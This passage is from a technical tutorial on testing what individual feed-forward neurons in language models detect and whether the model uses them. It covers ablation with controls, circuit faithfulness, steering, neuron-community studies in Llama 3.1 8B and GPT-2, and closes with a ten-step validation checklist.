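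The ranges also overlap considerably. For news topics in Llama, the ranges of two topics overlapped by less than a quarter in 18 percent of comparisons and by more than three-quarters in 28 percent. Haider and colleagues tested whether the ranges matter by setting 30 percent of the coordinates to zero, either always or only when the activation was in one topic's range. Both methods lowered accuracy on that topic by about 93 percentage points. Accuracy on the other topics fell by 66 points with the first method and 48 with the second, so the ranges separate the topics only partly.

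A feed-forward neuron's weak and strong firings may have different meanings, so both are worth checking. Reading 20 random firings from each of several activation ranges will show whether "weather" appears only in the highest range.

### Does removing the neuron matter?

All the tests so far concern what makes a neuron fire and don't show whether the model uses it. For example, Quirke and colleagues found many accurate German detectors in Pythia whose removal had no noticeable effect. Researchers test whether the model uses a neuron by ablating it, which means setting it to zero or to its average value. The average is usually safer, because the neuron may never be zero on real text.

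Any ablation changes the output a little, so the result should be compared with the effect of ablating random neurons. Ait Hou and Hwa did this for 53 words in GPT-2, with 142 neurons in each group. The table shows how much perplexity changed on sentences with each meaning.

| Neurons set to their average | Sentences with meaning A | Sentences with meaning B |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer meaning A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
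| Prefer meaning B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| No preference | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

The result for meaning B is convincing, but the result for meaning A is not, because random neurons changed perplexity on the same sentences more (by 0.64), though in the opposite direction. Both results would look like successes without the last row.

Random neurons can also be a weak control. Most neurons are nearly inactive on any given token, so removing a few at random usually does little. A stricter control would use neurons from the same layers that are about as active on the same text.

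### Necessity and sufficiency

Ablation tests whether neurons are necessary for a behavior. To test whether they are sufficient, researchers keep only those neurons and remove the rest. Arora and colleagues used both tests in their study of verb forms such as "is" and "are". They compared neurons with sparse autoencoder features by looking, for each kind of unit, for a circuit, a small set of connected units that accounts for the choice of verb form.

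Let m be the amount by which the model's score for the right form exceeds its score for the wrong one. Then

faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m with no units) / (m with all units − m with no units)

where removed units have their average values. Arora and colleagues calculate completeness in the same way, but with the circuit removed and everything else kept. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and, confusingly, a completeness of 0. For example, if m is 4 with all units, 0 with none, 3.6 with only the circuit and 0.4 without it, faithfulness is 0.9 and completeness is 0.1.

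In Llama 3.1 8B, about 100 neurons were enough to control the choice of verb, and circuits of neurons were as small as equally faithful circuits of autoencoder features. This removes one reason for preferring the features. An autoencoder only approximates the activations, so a circuit of features may have to include the error as an extra unit.

Arora and colleagues also tested descriptions by steering, or multiplying activations by a chosen factor. For a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, they sorted 23 neurons into six groups by their descriptions, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering changed the model's top answer for every group except "state", even though that group's neurons had plausible descriptions. In most of 50 such questions, changing the activation of a single "say a capital" neuron, about three-quarters of the way through the model, was enough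 to make the model name the state instead of the capital.

### Six neurons for "an"

In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) ran these tests on a much larger scale, without choosing the behaviors in advance. For each of ten million prompts, they found the five neurons per layer of Llama 3.1 8B that most affected the next token. They then grouped neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance, and tested the groups on ten million other prompts.

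One group of neurons makes the model continue "an" with a word that begins with a vowel. Shilov and colleagues tested six neurons from this group, each in a different layer, on 8,000 prompts ending in "an". They measured the change in the model's predictions with KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities stay the same. Four neurons in these layers were important on so many prompts that they called them "always on" and kept them in the last two tests.

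| Neurons set to zero in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Six random neurons | Near zero |
| The six "an" neurons | 4.99 |
| All 86,016 except the four always-on neurons | 3.15 |
| All except the six "an" neurons and the four always-on neurons | 0.053 |

The six neurons are therefore necessary and sufficient within these layers. Removing them damaged the prediction more than removing almost all the neurons did, so some of the other neurons probably make the prediction worse when the six are absent. The exceptions were mostly prompts such as "to give you an", where the rest of the phrase already suggests "example".

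The larger group that includes the six neurons is also very specific. It passed the tests on 20,339 prompts, and 99.7 percent of them ended in "an". However, one would still have to measure a neuron's precision over all tokens before calling it a detector for "an".

Shilov and colleagues then tried every combination of the six neurons on 100 prompts, still removing the other neurons in these layers except the always-on ones.

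| Neurons kept from the six | Mean KL divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| Only 11888 and 3846 | 0.07 |
| All except 11888 and 3846 | 0.65 |
| Only 11888 | 0.68 |
| All except 11888, 3846 and 14182 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

Neuron 11888 alone produces most of the group's effect, but the other five neurons can replace it almost perfectly, so someone who removed the neurons one at a time would conclude that none of them mattered. But in another group, which copies names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

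### How many predictions depend on a few neurons?

On 10.3 percent of the new prompts, a group of at most 128 neurons passed the tests and accounted for at least one layer's contribution to the prediction. Groups accounted for the contributions of at least four layers on 8.7 percent of prompts and at least twelve on 3.3 percent. The model has 32 layers, so these explanations are partial.

Shilov and colleagues tested each group on many combinations of its layers, so some groups passed by luck. In a smaller experiment, they shuffled neurons between groups, and the shuffled groups passed on 2.9 percent of prompts, compared with 9.9 percent for the real groups.

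The same experiment shows that the most active neurons are often not the ones that matter for the prediction. Shilov and colleagues normally rank neurons by activation multiplied by gradient, which estimates how much each neuron affects the prediction. When they ranked by the size of the activation alone, the groups passed on only 2.7 percent of prompts, no better than the shuffled groups. Multiplying the activation by the length of the output vector vᵢ made almost no difference. A search that starts from a layer's peaks would therefore miss most of these groups.

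The search excluded the last two layers because the effects there seemed less concentrated in a few neurons, even on single prompts. In XGLM, however, the last layers are the most peaked, as measured by activation flatness. The two findings come from different models, but a layer could well have a few very large activations and still depend on many neurons.

### Tracing what makes the neuron fire

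Another way to check a description is to look at where the neuron's input comes from. Knittel and Pfister (2026), in *Sparse Inter-Layer Dependencies of Transformer FFN Neurons*, use the fact that the residual stream is a sum. If an earlier neuron or attention output s has activation cₛ and output vector uₛ, the input to a later neuron with weights w is

Σₛ cₛ(w · uₛ) / Z + b

where Z is the rescaling before the layer and b is a constant. A source matters if its output vector is well aligned with w and its activation varies, so they rank sources by

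(w · uₛ)² · variance of cₛ/Z

For example, a source with an alignment of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 1, while one with an alignment of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 4 scores 0.16. Knittel and Pfister then replace every source except the highest-ranked ones with its average and check whether the neuron's input is still high on the tokens where it normally fires.

They tested four sizes of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 0.5B, and measured the AUROC, which is the probability that a token on which the neuron fires gets a higher input than one on which it doesn't. With 5 percent of the sources, the AUROC was above 0.9 in most layers. With randomly chosen sources, even 25 percent gave only about 0.7 to 0.86 in the middle layers. In the first layer, 1 percent was nearly enough, because the input there comes mostly from the token's own embedding and its position.

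A neuron in the last layer of the smallest GPT-2 has about 43,000 sources, so five percent is still more than 2,000. A neuron that rarely fires can also have a high AUROC but low precision, for the same reason as in the base-rate example. The test shows that the chosen sources are sufficient, but Knittel and Pfister did not test whether they are necessary.

The ranking is most useful for finding evidence that contradicts a neuron's supposed role. If a supposed topic detector depends almost entirely on the current token's embedding, it probably detects words instead.

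### A checklist

Steps 1 to 7 test what a neuron detects, and steps 8 to 10 test whether the model uses it.

1. Write down what should make the neuron fire and what should not, before looking at any new text.
2. Measure precision and recall on ordinary text from several sources, without balancing the examples. For a pattern on 1 in 10,000 tokens, use at least a million tokens.
3. Read random firings from every range of activation. In gated layers, include negative activations.
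4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for random neurons and random directions in the same layer, to see how often a convincing pattern appears by chance.
5. Test the same word with another meaning and the same meaning in other words. Move the pattern to different positions in the text.
6. Write new examples of the pattern, or have a language model write them, and count how many activate the neuron.
7. Trace the neuron's main sources and check that they fit the description.
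8. Set the neuron to its average value. Compare the damage on text with and without the pattern, and with the damage from removing equally active neurons in the same layer.
9. If nothing happens, look for neurons that are important on the same prompts and remove them together.
10. Keep only this group in its layers, remove the other neurons there, and check whether the prediction survives on new prompts.
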